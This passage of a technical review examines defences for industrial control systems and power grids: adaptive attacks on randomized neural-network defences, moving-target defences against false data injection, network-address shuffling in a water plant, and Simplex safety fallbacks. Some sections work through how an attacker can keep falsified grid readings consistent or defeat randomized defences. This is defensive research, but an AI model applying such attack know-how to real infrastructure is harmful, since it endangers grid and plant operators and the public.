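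Two of the defeated defences relied on randomness. One switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it only against single-gradient-step attacks. An attack that averaged over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to zero. The other resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over a sample of the patterns. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten trials.

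The attacker in these tests has the weights and lacks only the random draws, so he can do all the averaging on his own computer, where the defender cannot detect it. An attacker without the weights must send about ten times as many queries to average over ten draws. Randomness therefore gives some protection against him, particularly if a detector flags the queries or the operators replace the network before he finishes.

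Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, one of which is that a single-step attack does more damage than one that takes many steps. Morphence-2.0 shows this sign on MNIST, where it classified 86% of images from the single-step FGSM attack correctly, but 94% of those from the many-step PGD attack. This is probably because both attacks were aimed at the base network, so PGD's extra steps fitted the images to that network rather than to the networks in use. Designers have since used the five signs to test defences, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass this test and still depend on masking.

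### Attacks designed for the defence

After 2018, designers began routinely testing their defences against adaptive attackers, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past each of the 13 recent defences they examined, nearly all of which had already been tested against some adaptive attack.

One of the 13 defences combined the outputs of a pool of networks trained to disagree with one another. Its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from ten to 250 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. Adding a second, quite different attack and repeating it brought accuracy to zero. All of this used existing techniques, and the original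 test's main flaw was that it stopped too early. The accuracy of a second pool, in which each network learned a slightly different task, fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Following the average gradient of a small pool of networks can miss attacks that would work. Suppose the defender chooses between two networks at random with equal probability. The first makes a mistake if the attacker shifts one reading by more than 0.8, and the second if he shifts another reading by more than 0.8. The attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of 1. The average gradient points midway between the two directions, so an attacker who follows it shifts each reading by 0.71 and fools neither network. If he puts the whole change into one reading, he fools the system half the time. A designer who tested only the averaging attack would wrongly report perfect robustness.

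*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that this happens in practice. Its attack goes through the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the pool's average accuracy. The paper tests the attack on a defence that trains one network adversarially, trains a second on the inputs that fool the first, and chooses between them at random. On CIFAR-10, the pair seemed to be right on 61.1% of attacked images when the attacker averaged over the two networks, but it was right on only 40.7% under the new attack. The first network alone was right on 45.7%, so adding the second had made the system worse. Results were similar for five network designs and four sets of images.

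Low transfer between networks did not protect a pool either. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses, each of which was right on about 87% of the inputs made to fool the others. With t = 0.13, the pool formula predicts that an input made to fool one of them would fool a randomly chosen network 42% of the time. The attack on all three fooled a randomly chosen network 85% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two measurements may have allowed input changes of different sizes, but the gap is large. The formula is therefore best treated as an estimate of the success rate of an attacker who does not know about the pool or does not adapt to it.

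Random choice may still be useful. Earlier theory shows that a suitable random mixture can beat any single network, though good mixtures have been hard to find. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), works out when a mixture can do this and proposes a way to train such mixtures.

### Recent tests, and learned controllers

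*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes GCD, a defence that misdirects attackers who estimate gradients from the network's scores. The misdirection is consistent because averaging cancels random errors but not a constant one. GCD kept its performance against averaging and against a second attack that tries to learn the defence's pattern. It presumably does little against an attacker who has the weights, because it is designed to defend against queries.

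The nearest recent work on a physical system protects an attack detector. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) considers an attacker who knows a grid's equations and, like a covert attacker, falsifies its measurements without raising the residue. A neural network can learn to recognise such attacks, but the attacker can then adjust the false values to fool the network too.

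In their defence, a pool of networks judges the measurements together, and the operator keeps updating the pool. In simulations, it detected the adjusted attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. When the operator also changed the electrical properties of some power lines and retrained the networks to match, accuracy rose above 99%. The physical change makes the attacker's equations outdated. The pool itself helps only if attacks that fool one network tend not to fool the others, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's results cast doubt on whether that protection would hold against an attacker who targeted all the networks.

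Using a pool of networks to detect attacks may suit control systems better than drawing one network at random. The controller can give several networks the same readings and raise an alarm if their outputs differ sharply, so an attacker has to fool all of them in the same way. In Rashid and Such's tests, a detector that rejected a program if any of its models flagged it was among the hardest to get past, but it also rejected many harmless programs.

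Few studies seem to have tested rotating reinforcement-learning controllers against attackers who adapt to them. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes a related drone controller. It has several policies, each trained against attacks of a different strength, and learns to use the one whose expected rewards the current attack disturbs least. The paper's proof depends on this choice settling down, so the controller becomes predictable against a steady attack.

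A convincing test would give the attacker copies of all the policies, let him plan a whole sequence of false readings against them together, and measure how far he moves the plant. The image tests measure the percentage of wrong commands, which is a poor guide to how far the plant moves, because feedback may correct a brief error and a few badly timed errors may cause a crash.

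## What do moving parameters cost a working plant or grid?

A plant must work at every setting the defender chooses and move between settings without an upset. Switching too fast can make a control loop unstable, and encryption adds delay. The table below lists other drawbacks for operators, most of which researchers have measured only in simulation.

| Cost | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running away from the optimum | The cheapest setting is in use only part of the time | Simulated power grids |
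| Switching transients | Signals arrive late or get lost during a change | An emulated water plant, and a grid test with some real hardware |
| False alarms | The detector mistakes noise, or the change itself, for an attack | Simulation |
| Wear | Equipment moves more often | No measurements in the studies below |
| Retesting | Someone has to show that each setting is safe | A proposed schedule |
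| Harder fault diagnosis | A fault and a secret change can look alike | A simulated test with worn equipment |

### Changing the reactance of power lines

Power flows along a line when the voltage waves at its two ends are out of phase. In the usual simplified model, the flow equals the difference between the two phase angles divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. The control centre measures the flows, estimates the angles and checks that all the readings are consistent. This check compares readings taken at the same moment, whereas the detectors described so far compare each reading with a prediction from earlier ones.

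Wang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense*, use a grid of three buses (junctions such as substations) joined in a triangle.

| Line | Reactance | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from bus 1 to bus 2 | 0.0504 | 107.26 MW |
| 2, from bus 1 to bus 3 | 0.0572 | 24.74 MW |
| 3, from bus 3 to bus 2 | 0.0636 | 62.74 MW |

The angle between buses 1 and 2 must come out the same by either route, so the flows f and reactances x satisfy

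x₁f₁ = x₂f₂ + x₃f₃

With the numbers in the table, this is 5.41 = 1.42 + 3.99. An attacker who knows the reactances can falsify the readings and keep the two sides equal. If he adds 10 MW to the reading for line 2 and 10 × 0.0572 / 0.0504 = 11.35 MW to the reading for line 1, the check still passes.

Now suppose the operator secretly raises the reactance of line 1 by 20%, to 0.0605. An extra 10 MW on line 2 should then come with an extra 9.45 MW on line 1, so the attacker's reading is 1.9 MW too high. Operators can make such changes with D-FACTS devices, which they attach to transmission lines to steer power and reduce losses. These devices can typically change a line's reactance by 20–50%, according to *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021).

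Changing line 1 does not expose an attack that leaves line 1's reading unchanged, such as one that adds 10 MW to line 3's reading and subtracts 11.1 MW from line 2's. Lowering lines 1 and 3 by 5% each would expose that attack, but would miss any that leaves line 2's reading unchanged. A single change can expose every attack only if the grid has at least twice as many lines as unknown angles. This grid has three lines and two unknown angles, because bus 1 is the reference, so no single change can expose every attack on it.

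Larger grids often have too few devices. Wang and colleagues cite a 48-bus system with devices on only five of its 65 lines, where changing the reactances would expose just 10.6% of attacks.

The ratios between the reactances also have to change. If the operator raised all three by 20%, both sides of the equation would grow by the same factor and every old attack would still go undetected. The setting that minimises losses in the three-bus example does almost exactly this, so the attack on lines 1 and 2 would cause a mismatch of only 0.03 MW.

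*Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) found that, without measurement noise, the size of the change hardly affects how many independent kinds of attack remain hidden. In the three-bus grid, raising line 1 by 2% exposes the same attacks as raising it by 20%, but the mismatch is 0.2 MW instead of 1.9 MW, and ordinary measurement noise could easily hide a mismatch that small. An operator who wants reliable detection therefore needs large changes.

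### What detection adds to the generation bill

Grid operators use a calculation called optimal power flow to find the cheapest way of meeting demand within the limits of the lines and generators. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, were the first to weigh how well changing line reactances helps detect attacks against the cost of moving away from this optimum. Larger changes expose more attacks but cost more. Changing random lines by random amounts may expose very few attacks, so an operator could pay for the changes and get little protection. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the extra cost to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not anyone attacks.

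In the three-bus grid, the lowest-loss setting loses 1.167 MW in the lines. Raising line 1 by 20% increases the loss by 12%, to 1.310 MW, and lowering lines 1 and 3 increases it by 55%, to 1.806 MW. Wang and colleagues propose using these two settings briefly, one after the other, and then returning to the lowest-loss setting. If each takes up 5% of the cycle, the average loss is only about 3% above the minimum.

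The two settings together expose every attack that lasts through the whole cycle. However, if an attack starts just after the grid returns to its cheapest setting, almost nothing would expose it for the next nine-tenths of the cycle. The cost is low partly because the grid is unprotected most of the time.

The faster attackers learn, the more often the operator has to pay for a change. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite earlier work in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of measurements to learn enough about a 14-bus grid. Collecting these at intervals of 5 to 10 seconds takes between 42 minutes and 2.8 hours. Lakshminarayana and Yau give hourly changes as an example, which would be slightly too slow to stop the fastest attacker in that range.

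An attacker may also notice the change and start learning again. The *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) describes changes that stay hidden because they do not alter the power flows, but hiding a change this way means it cannot expose every attack.

### Varied plans from a diffusion model

An optimiser tends to choose nearly the same reactances whenever demand is similar, so an attacker repeatedly sees similar settings. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) instead generate several different plans for each situation. They use a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step until they resemble its training examples. The model first chooses which lines to change, then by how much, and finally corrects the amounts to allow for the lines' effects on one another.

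The training examples came from running Lakshminarayana and Yau's optimiser many times from random starting points. Plans that combined good detection with low cost counted for more in training. Xiao and Weng then simulated two standard test grids with devices on a fifth of the lines and set the detector to give a false alarm in 5% of checks.

| Test grid and method | Attacks detected | Added generation cost per hour | Plans with a workable power flow | Time per plan |
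|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses, optimiser | 95.7% | $5,300 | 97.7% | 19.5 s |
| 118 buses, reinforcement learning | 88.3% | $7,600 | 78.7% | 0.12 s |
| 118 buses, diffusion | 98.5% | $1,700 | 94.3% | 0.59 s |
| 300 buses, optimiser | 94.1% | $18,600 | 95.0% | 96.4 s |
| 300 buses, diffusion | 97.3% | $5,400 | 91.8% | 1.43 s |

Generating power for the standard 118-bus grid costs roughly $130,000 an hour, so the diffusion model adds a little over 1% and the optimiser about 4%. Even the lower figure comes to about $15 million a year. The added cost may be higher in practice, because Xiao and Weng measured it from randomly chosen starting reactances. Some of their changes may have moved the grid closer to its cheapest setting, whereas an operator who already runs the grid there can only move away from it.

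False alarms would also be a problem. A control centre that ran the check every ten seconds would get 18 an hour at a 5% false-alarm rate. A higher threshold would reduce them but would also lower the detection rates in the table.

To test the value of variety, Xiao and Weng simulated an attacker who trains a neural network on past measurements to make false ones that look normal. The detector caught fewer attacks when the attacker had more measurements, and detection fell fastest with the optimiser. Detection held up best when the plan was chosen at random from five generated ones. The randomness seems to cost little, since the $1,700 is an average over all the workable plans, not the cost of the best one. However, the attacker did not have the trained diffusion model, and Xiao and Weng leave attackers who learn to recognise recurring settings to future work.

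Having several plans also helps when some devices are busy with their ordinary work of controlling power flow. With about a fifth of the devices unavailable, at least one of the five generated plans was still usable in about 80% of cases, compared with roughly 25% for the optimiser's single plan.

### Changing the sensors instead of the grid

An operator can avoid the extra generation cost by changing the sensors' gains instead of the lines. In *Moving Target Defense Approach to Detecting Stuxnet-like Attacks*, Tian, Tan and colleagues argue that changing the plant is expensive and may make it unstable, while changing the gains costs almost nothing. Each sensor multiplies its reading by a secret factor generated from a seed, and the control centre uses the same seed to correct for it. In a simulation of voltage control on a 39-bus grid, this detected a covert attack about half the time in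 the first period and almost always within four periods. When the noise doubled, the factors had to vary twice as much to keep the detection rate at 80%.

Tian and colleagues rule out ordinary encryption because an attacker might steal the keys, but an attacker might steal the seed in the same way. Like the other secret changes to sensors, the factors don't protect against someone who heats a thermometer.

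*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shuffles the sensors' labels. If an attacker alters the reading labelled sensor 7, the control centre may find that it really came from sensor 12, where the false value does not fit. A reinforcement-learning agent decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how the control centre should restore the order. On a 14-bus grid, restoring the order with the shuffle's seed takes about 1.5 milliseconds. Without the seed, the control centre can predict the readings and match them to the sensors, which takes about 90 milliseconds.

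The table gives results from simulated grids. The adaptive attacker also uses reinforcement learning and can see what share of the sensors ROAM is shuffling.

| Grid | False values that hit their target undetected | The same, adaptive attacker | Error in the targeted readings | The same, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 15% | 38% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 32% | 58% |
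| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5% | 21% |

The detector caught over 92% of the altered readings in every case. But the adaptive attacker made the control centre's estimate of the grid's state much less accurate, even on the two grids where fewer of his false values reached their target sensors undetected. That count excludes false values that reached the wrong sensor and went undetected there.

A stolen seed can make this defence worse than having no defence. When a fifth of the sensors on the 14-bus grid were shuffled by seed alone, 46% of the false values hit their targets undetected, compared with 31% without any shuffling. Haider and colleagues explain that the control centre moved false values back to where the attacker wanted them when it tried to restore the order. ROAM limits the damage by using prediction to restore some sensors, though they have not yet measured how well the combination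 works after a theft.

In a test of ROAM with some real hardware, a real-time simulator reproduced the 118-bus grid and fed 18 virtual sensors and one physical one. ROAM shuffled the labels every three seconds. By the end of the session the detection rate was 83%, about ten points lower than in the pure simulation. The control centre first processed a reading under the new labels an average of 78 milliseconds after each shuffle, and the longest delay was 383 milliseconds. These sensors report 30 to 60 times a second, so the longest delay spanned between 11 and 23 reports.

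Haider and colleagues assume that an attacker can't work out the new labels by matching readings, because he would have to finish within a single report. But in the hardware test, each set of labels lasted three seconds. An attacker who worked out the labels in 90 milliseconds, as the control centre did on the small grid, could have used them for most of that time.

### Shuffling network addresses in a water plant

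The most detailed measurements of switching transients come from a defence that does not change the controller's parameters. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) change the network addresses of a plant's control devices so that an intruder cannot rely on the results of a network scan. They tested this defence on a model of SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers use for security experiments, simulating both the network and the plant's physics.

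The plant's computers keep using fixed addresses, and the network switches translate these into temporary ones from a pool of 32. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes a new set of temporary addresses every 160 seconds on average. Before each change, a neural network trained on the plant's records forecasts the tank levels and acidity for the next ten seconds. BALLAST vetoes the change if the forecast comes too close to an alarm limit. In the first tank, for example, the alarm limits are 500 and 800 millimetres, and the forecast must stay between 542 and 758. BALLAST vetoes about one proposal in ten.

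If BALLAST allows the change, new connections use the new addresses at once, while the old addresses keep working for another 16 milliseconds so that messages in transit can arrive.

The table compares BALLAST with a fixed network, a scheme that shuffles every minute without checks, and RL-MTD, the closest learning-based scheme. Each had 50 half-hour runs. Jitter is the variation in message delay. Tracking error is the average squared deviation of the water's acidity from its target, on a common scale. A violation means a level or the acidity stayed outside its alarm limits for two consecutive readings, one second apart.

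| Scheme | Probes that found a device | Jitter, 99th percentile | Messages lost | Tracking error | Violations | Normal traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses | 99.5% | 1.4 ms | 0% | 0.042 | 0 | – |
| Shuffle every minute | 35.2% | 55.4 ms | 12.3% | 1.920 | 16 | 2.10% |
| RL-MTD | 12.4% | 40.6 ms | 5.9% | 0.920 | 5 | 4.50% |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 8.9 ms | 0.08% | 0.048 | 0 | 0.03% |

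BALLAST cut the success rate of scanning by 85%, mostly by moving the addresses. On a fixed network, the intruder finds all seven devices in about 12 seconds and then hits one with every probe. If he had to keep guessing among 32 addresses, he would succeed 22% of the time, a cut of 78%. The rest of the reduction comes from slowing down and blocking anyone who tries too many unused addresses.

The jitter stayed well within the limit of 50 milliseconds, a tenth of the controllers' 500-millisecond cycle. Lost messages mattered mainly when a pump or valve was about to move. A version without the gradual handover lost 11.3% of messages, nearly twice as many as RL-MTD. Its tracking error was still only 0.055, because the veto confined the changes to quiet moments. A version without the veto had eight violations.

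The gradual handover also reduces false alarms, each of which can block a genuine command. A message that arrives just after its address has expired looks like a probe from an intruder. In a half-hour run with about 110,000 normal exchanges, BALLAST wrongly flagged about 33 and RL-MTD nearly 5,000.

An attacker might also watch the addresses change and try to predict the next ones. He succeeded 45.2% of the time when BALLAST took no precautions, and 8.3% of the time when it used random timing and limited the more predictable kind of shuffle. Guessing would succeed 3.1% of the time, so he can still partly learn the schedule's pattern. An insider who already knows a device's real address can still command it without predicting anything.

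### How far to trust the veto

BALLAST had no violations in fifty half-hour runs, but those runs total only 25 hours, and its true rate could still be as high as 5.8% per run, or about one violation every nine hours. If BALLAST and RL-MTD were equally safe, a gap as large as zero violations against five would occur by chance about one time in 18. A scheme that changed addresses only after an anomaly alarm was harder to beat on safety than RL-MTD, with one violation and a tracking error of 0.120.

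The veto comes from a learned model and, unlike a verified fallback, carries no proof of safety. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues set one of its safety margins at a level that forecast errors exceeded only 1% of the time on records held out from training. They added a second margin for the disturbance that the change itself might cause. Neither margin bounds the error in conditions unlike the training data, and the researchers say that their result is not a proof of safety.

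They also acknowledge that the forecast may be unnecessary, because an address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while a tank takes minutes to respond. Checking whether the plant is near its target at the time of the change might work as well, but they have not tried it.

The only BALLAST measurements taken on real devices are computing times. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, forecasting for a full refresh of the model took 105 milliseconds, twice the time allowed. A single decision needs a smaller calculation, which should take about 18 milliseconds.

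Real network switches could be a bigger obstacle. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite tests of six commercial models. Two of them slowed to 12 and 30 rule changes a second when old and new rules overlapped, as they do during the handover. Each new set of addresses requires 14 rule changes, so the slower switch would take more than a second. The team expects first results from industrial hardware in early 2027.

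### Wear, retesting and faults

BALLAST changes addresses about 22 times an hour, or nearly 200,000 times a year. This doesn't wear out software, but it would probably wear out a motorised valve. Hourly changes to a power line's reactance would total 8,760 a year. Xiao and Weng suggest combining these changes with adjustments the devices already make, to limit switching and wear, but they do not estimate how much sooner a device would fail.

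Retesting becomes harder as the number of settings grows. The 118-bus grid has 37 devices, and if each had only three positions, there would be about 450 million billion combinations. Nobody can test them all in advance, so the operator has to check each plan by calculation just before using it. About one in 18 of the diffusion model's plans for that grid had no workable power flow, and the operator would have to reject those.

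A plant also needs testing when the defence is new to it. For BALLAST, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues propose 14 days of observation without changes, then 14 days of cautious operation with 5,000 changes and no violations. The second stage allows at most one change every four minutes, or 5,040 in 14 days, so reaching 5,000 at a more normal pace would take longer than 14 days.

Secret changes can also mislead the people who maintain the plant. In the three-bus grid, raising the reactance of line 1 by 20% lowers the line's flow from 107 to 101 MW if generation and demand stay the same. Engineers who don't know about the change might look for a fault. They need a record of which setting was in force at each moment, and that record would be very useful to an attacker.

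A real fault can also weaken the defence. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated worn equipment by making BALLAST's model of the plant out of date. There was one violation in 50 runs when a pump was 10% less efficient than the model assumed. There were five when several kinds of wear were combined, as many as RL-MTD had with no veto. BALLAST also detected 78% of an intruder's stray probes, down from 94%, because the veto blocked more address changes. This would look like a quiet network to an operator, so the researchers advise treating a falling detection rate as a sign that the plant needs maintenance.

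## How should concealment and change be combined with a verified fallback?

A verified fallback has a safety proof, which BALLAST's learned veto lacks. The proof does not depend on secrecy, but it relies on assumptions about the plant and its sensors, which some moving-target defences change.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to attach a fallback is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control from the learned controller to the fallback before the plant leaves the set of states from which the fallback can recover it. Lui Sha pioneered the architecture, and engineers have used it in pacemakers, aircraft electronics and remote-controlled cars.

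*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule for when the fallback should take over. At every step, the module calculates the paths the plant could take if the learned controller stayed in charge for one more step and the fallback then took over. If any of these paths is unsafe, the fallback takes over immediately. Under this rule, a plant that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it.

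Take a plant that is unstable when left alone:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1

Suppose the plant is unharmed while x is between −5 and 5. The fallback pushes the state towards zero as hard as it can. A state of 4 falls to 4.8 − 1 = 3.8, then to 3.56, and reaches zero in nine steps. A state of 5 stays at 6 − 1 = 5, and a state of 5.1 grows whatever the fallback does. The fallback can therefore bring the state back to zero only when |x| < 5.

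When x is positive, the worst command the learned controller can give is +1, which takes the plant to 1.2x + 1 in one step. This equals 5 when x is 3.33, so a module that does not inspect commands must hand control to the fallback by |x| = 3.33. If the module can check each command before it reaches the plant, the learned controller can stay in control beyond that point. For example, the module can accept any command below 0.2 at x = 4, and any command below −0.4 at x = 4.5.

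Abdi and colleagues also order the calculations so that the plant receives the fallback's command if the learned controller crashes or otherwise fails to produce one. At each step the fallback runs first and places its command in the actuator's buffer. The learned controller runs next, and the module replaces the waiting command only if the new one is safe.

On plants with many states, engineers usually cannot find the whole recoverable set, so they prove safety for a smaller one. They look for a linear fallback, u = Kx, and a matrix P such that xᵀPx always decreases under that fallback. The states where xᵀPx is below 1 form an ellipsoid, and a plant that starts inside it stays inside. Engineers have used this method for automated landings of an F-16 fighter. In the one-state plant, the rule u = −0.25x would stay within the command limits only up to |x| = 4. The proved set would end there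 instead of at |x| = 5, and the module would have to act by |x| = 2.5.

The module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the state falls below 3.33, a faulty controller may push the state back out immediately. Nesti and colleagues mention one remedy, hysteresis, which means using a lower threshold for the return, say 1.

### Which changes affect the proof

The defender can retrain the learned controller, rotate it or hide its weights without redoing the proof, because the threshold of 3.33 already allows for the worst possible command, whichever network gives it. Encrypting the learned controller's signals doesn't require a new proof either, provided that the decision module sits at the plant and receives the readings unencrypted and on time.

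Changing the plant, by contrast, can reduce the range in which the learned controller is allowed to operate. Suppose a moving-target defence varies the coefficient between 1.1 and 1.2. If the coefficient stayed at 1.1 and the state could safely reach 10, the fallback could recover from any state below 10, and the module could wait until 8.18 before switching to it. But at x = 7, a change to 1.2 would make the state grow to 7.4 even with the fallback at full effort. A proof that covers any order of changes must therefore use 1.2, which leaves the learned controller only 41% of the range it would have at a constant 1.1.

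| Assumption about the plant | Fallback can recover below | Module must act by |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient always 1.1 | 10 | 8.18 |
| Coefficient up to 1.2 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Up to 1.2, with disturbances of up to 0.1 per step | 4.5 | 2.83 |
| Up to 1.2, with the handover one step late | 5 | 1.94 |
| Coefficient up to 1.3 | 3.33 | 1.79 |

The last row matters because an attacker may be able to change the plant too, for instance by adding a load. If he raises the coefficient to 1.3 and the module still waits until 3.33, one bad command takes the plant to 5.33, and the fallback cannot bring it back. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, December 2025), a review of resilience research, lists this kind of physical manipulation as one of four gaps in the field. Few working systems treat a change in the plant's behaviour as a security warning.

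The defender could recover some of the lost range by using 8.18 while the coefficient is 1.1 and allowing a change to 1.2 only when |x| is below 3.33. If a change is overdue, the fallback can bring the state down first, which takes 13 steps from 8. Without this rule, an attacker could prevent the change indefinitely by keeping the state above 3.33.

The module would then have to determine which mode the plant is actually in. If it derives the mode from the seed and loses synchronisation with the plant, it may apply the limit of 8.18 to a plant whose coefficient is 1.2. It is safer to measure the mode directly, for example with a switch on the valve that changes it, or to always use the limit of 3.33.

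With one state, checking the worst coefficient is enough. With several states, checking each mode separately is not enough, because two loops that are safe separately can be unstable when they alternate, as M₁ and M₂ were earlier. One way to cover every switch is to find a single matrix P for which xᵀPx decreases in all the modes. No such matrix exists for M₁ and M₂, so the defender would have to hold each mode for a minimum time and include that time in the proof.

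### Watching the software as well as the plant

A module that monitors only the plant cannot detect an intruder until the intruder starts to move the plant. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) also monitored how long the control software took to run. Their plant was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart keeps upright. A PC ran the main controller, and a separate trusted chip held the fallback, the decision module and a timing monitor.

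The PC sent the chip a message at the start and end of each control calculation, which normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds. The chip took over if the calculation lasted less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds. It also timed the PC's idle periods, so that malware could not simply run between calculations.

To imitate malware, Mohan and colleagues added a short loop of arithmetic to the controller. Even one pass through the loop fell outside the normal range, and the monitor could detect the intrusion within 5.7 microseconds. They also tested a module that monitored only the pendulum against an attacker who applied full voltage in the most damaging direction. That module took five control steps, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack.

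That is about 17,500 times as long, but the comparison makes timing look more valuable than it is, because a correctly designed module that watches only the plant still hands over control in time for the fallback to recover. Early detection mainly gives the intruder less time to do other things, such as study the controller or attack another machine.

Timing is also less informative for a neural network. A typical network carries out the same multiplications whatever its weights are, so the timing could be unchanged after an intruder has overwritten them. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics chips, which often run such networks, have highly variable response times. The monitor would have to accept a wide range of response times, and malware could run without exceeding that range.

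Even the simple pendulum controller occasionally took much longer than usual because other devices were using the same data bus. Each delay could cause a needless handover, although Mohan and colleagues expect industrial hardware to be more regular. A defender who rotates networks of different sizes would need a separate time limit for each, and anyone who could measure the timing could tell which network was running.

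The fallback protects only against dangers that its designers thought of. Stuxnet ran motors at very high speeds and then very low ones. Mohan and colleagues point out that a decision module would let such commands through unless its designers had programmed it to check for them.

The sensor wiring is a less prominent feature of their design than the timing monitor, but it may matter more. The pendulum's sensors connected to the trusted chip, which passed the readings on to the PC, so malware on the PC could falsify what the main controller received but not what the decision module received.

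### Restarting and diversifying the software

A fallback keeps the plant safe but does not remove the intruder. Several designs remove the intruder by restarting the controller from a clean copy. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes and compares the main ones.

YOLO, short for "You Only Live Once", restarts the controller at regular intervals whether or not anyone has attacked it. Each restart clears the memory and loads the software from a read-only source. YOLO also changes the software's internal arrangement each time, so an attack that worked before the restart may fail afterwards.

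BFT++ runs several controllers and keeps one as a backup. The others run differently arranged versions of the same software. Many attacks depend on exact memory locations, so an attack that takes over one version will probably crash another. The crash reveals the attack, and the system restores the controllers from the backup. According to Bulusu, the backup receives every input after a short delay, so it can discard the harmful input before processing it.

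Both designs are moving-target defences for software, and they combine well with a safety proof. Rearranging a program in memory does not change the commands it calculates, so engineers only have to show that the plant can survive the restarts, without analysing a new plant or control law.

Suppose an intruder takes over the one-state plant when x is 0 and commands +1 at every step until the restart begins. While the controller restarts, the command is zero and x keeps growing by 20% a step. The table shows how long the restart can take if x must stay below 5, and how many steps of full correction then bring it back to zero.

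| Steps under the intruder | Longest restart | State at the end of the restart | Steps to return to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 steps | 4.30 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 steps | 4.56 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 step | 4.37 | 12 |
| 4 | None: already past 5 | – | – |

Restarts alone would not protect this plant from an attacker who gets back in immediately each time, because the plant would never get a step of correct control. YOLO therefore suits plants that tend to settle by themselves. A related design runs a fallback after each restart, with all outside connections closed, before the main controller resumes.

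### The vehicle-following comparison

Al Maruf and colleagues tested the designs on a simulated car that follows another. In the paper's units, the distance between the cars started at 3 and had to stay above 2. The following car received a new command every tenth of a second, and the attacker tried to make it move closer to the car ahead.

| Design | Repeating cycle, in control steps | Time under correct control | Largest loss of distance |
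|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a crash | 3 attacked, 1 restarting, 2 normal | 33% | 0.090 |
| BFT++ | 2 attacked, 2 restoring, 4 normal | 50% | 0.109 |
| YOLO | 5 attacked, 5 restarting | 0% | 0.115 |
| Regular restart followed by a fallback | 3 attacked, 1 restarting, 1 on the fallback | 20% | 0.132 |
| Simplex | Random faults, no attacker | – | 0.130 |

All the designs kept the cars at least 2.87 apart, so the test does little to show which design is better. YOLO worked without any correct control because the car slows down by itself when its controller is off. The paper credits the best result to the number of adjustable settings in that design. But in that design's test, the attacker also held control for only three steps at a time and had to wait at least two steps after the restart before regaining it, so the designs did not face equal attacks.

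The paper concludes that Simplex and S3A are unsuitable for systems under attack, because the same flaw might affect both the main controller and the fallback. That worry is reasonable when both run on one computer, but S3A puts its fallback on a separate chip to avoid this problem, and the comparison included no attacks on either design. Using Simplex and restarts together, as in the design with a fallback after each restart, seems more sensible because the restart removes the intruder and the fallback keeps the plant safe for the moment.

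All the results also assume that nobody falsifies the sensors.

### Letting the fallback use learned information

Simple fallbacks tend to be overcautious. A self-driving car, for example, may have a basic laser-based detector that stops the car for any nearby obstacle the neural network has missed. The detector can't determine which lane the obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

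*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but for one in the next lane it only releases the throttle. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified information like this.

In simulation, the network was made to miss a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs when the network drove alone, while the earlier and new safety layers both stopped it every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but the car completed only one of ten routes with the earlier layer and seven with the new one. In a separate simulation, the safety layer reported the obstacle to the planning software, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes instead of just stopping.

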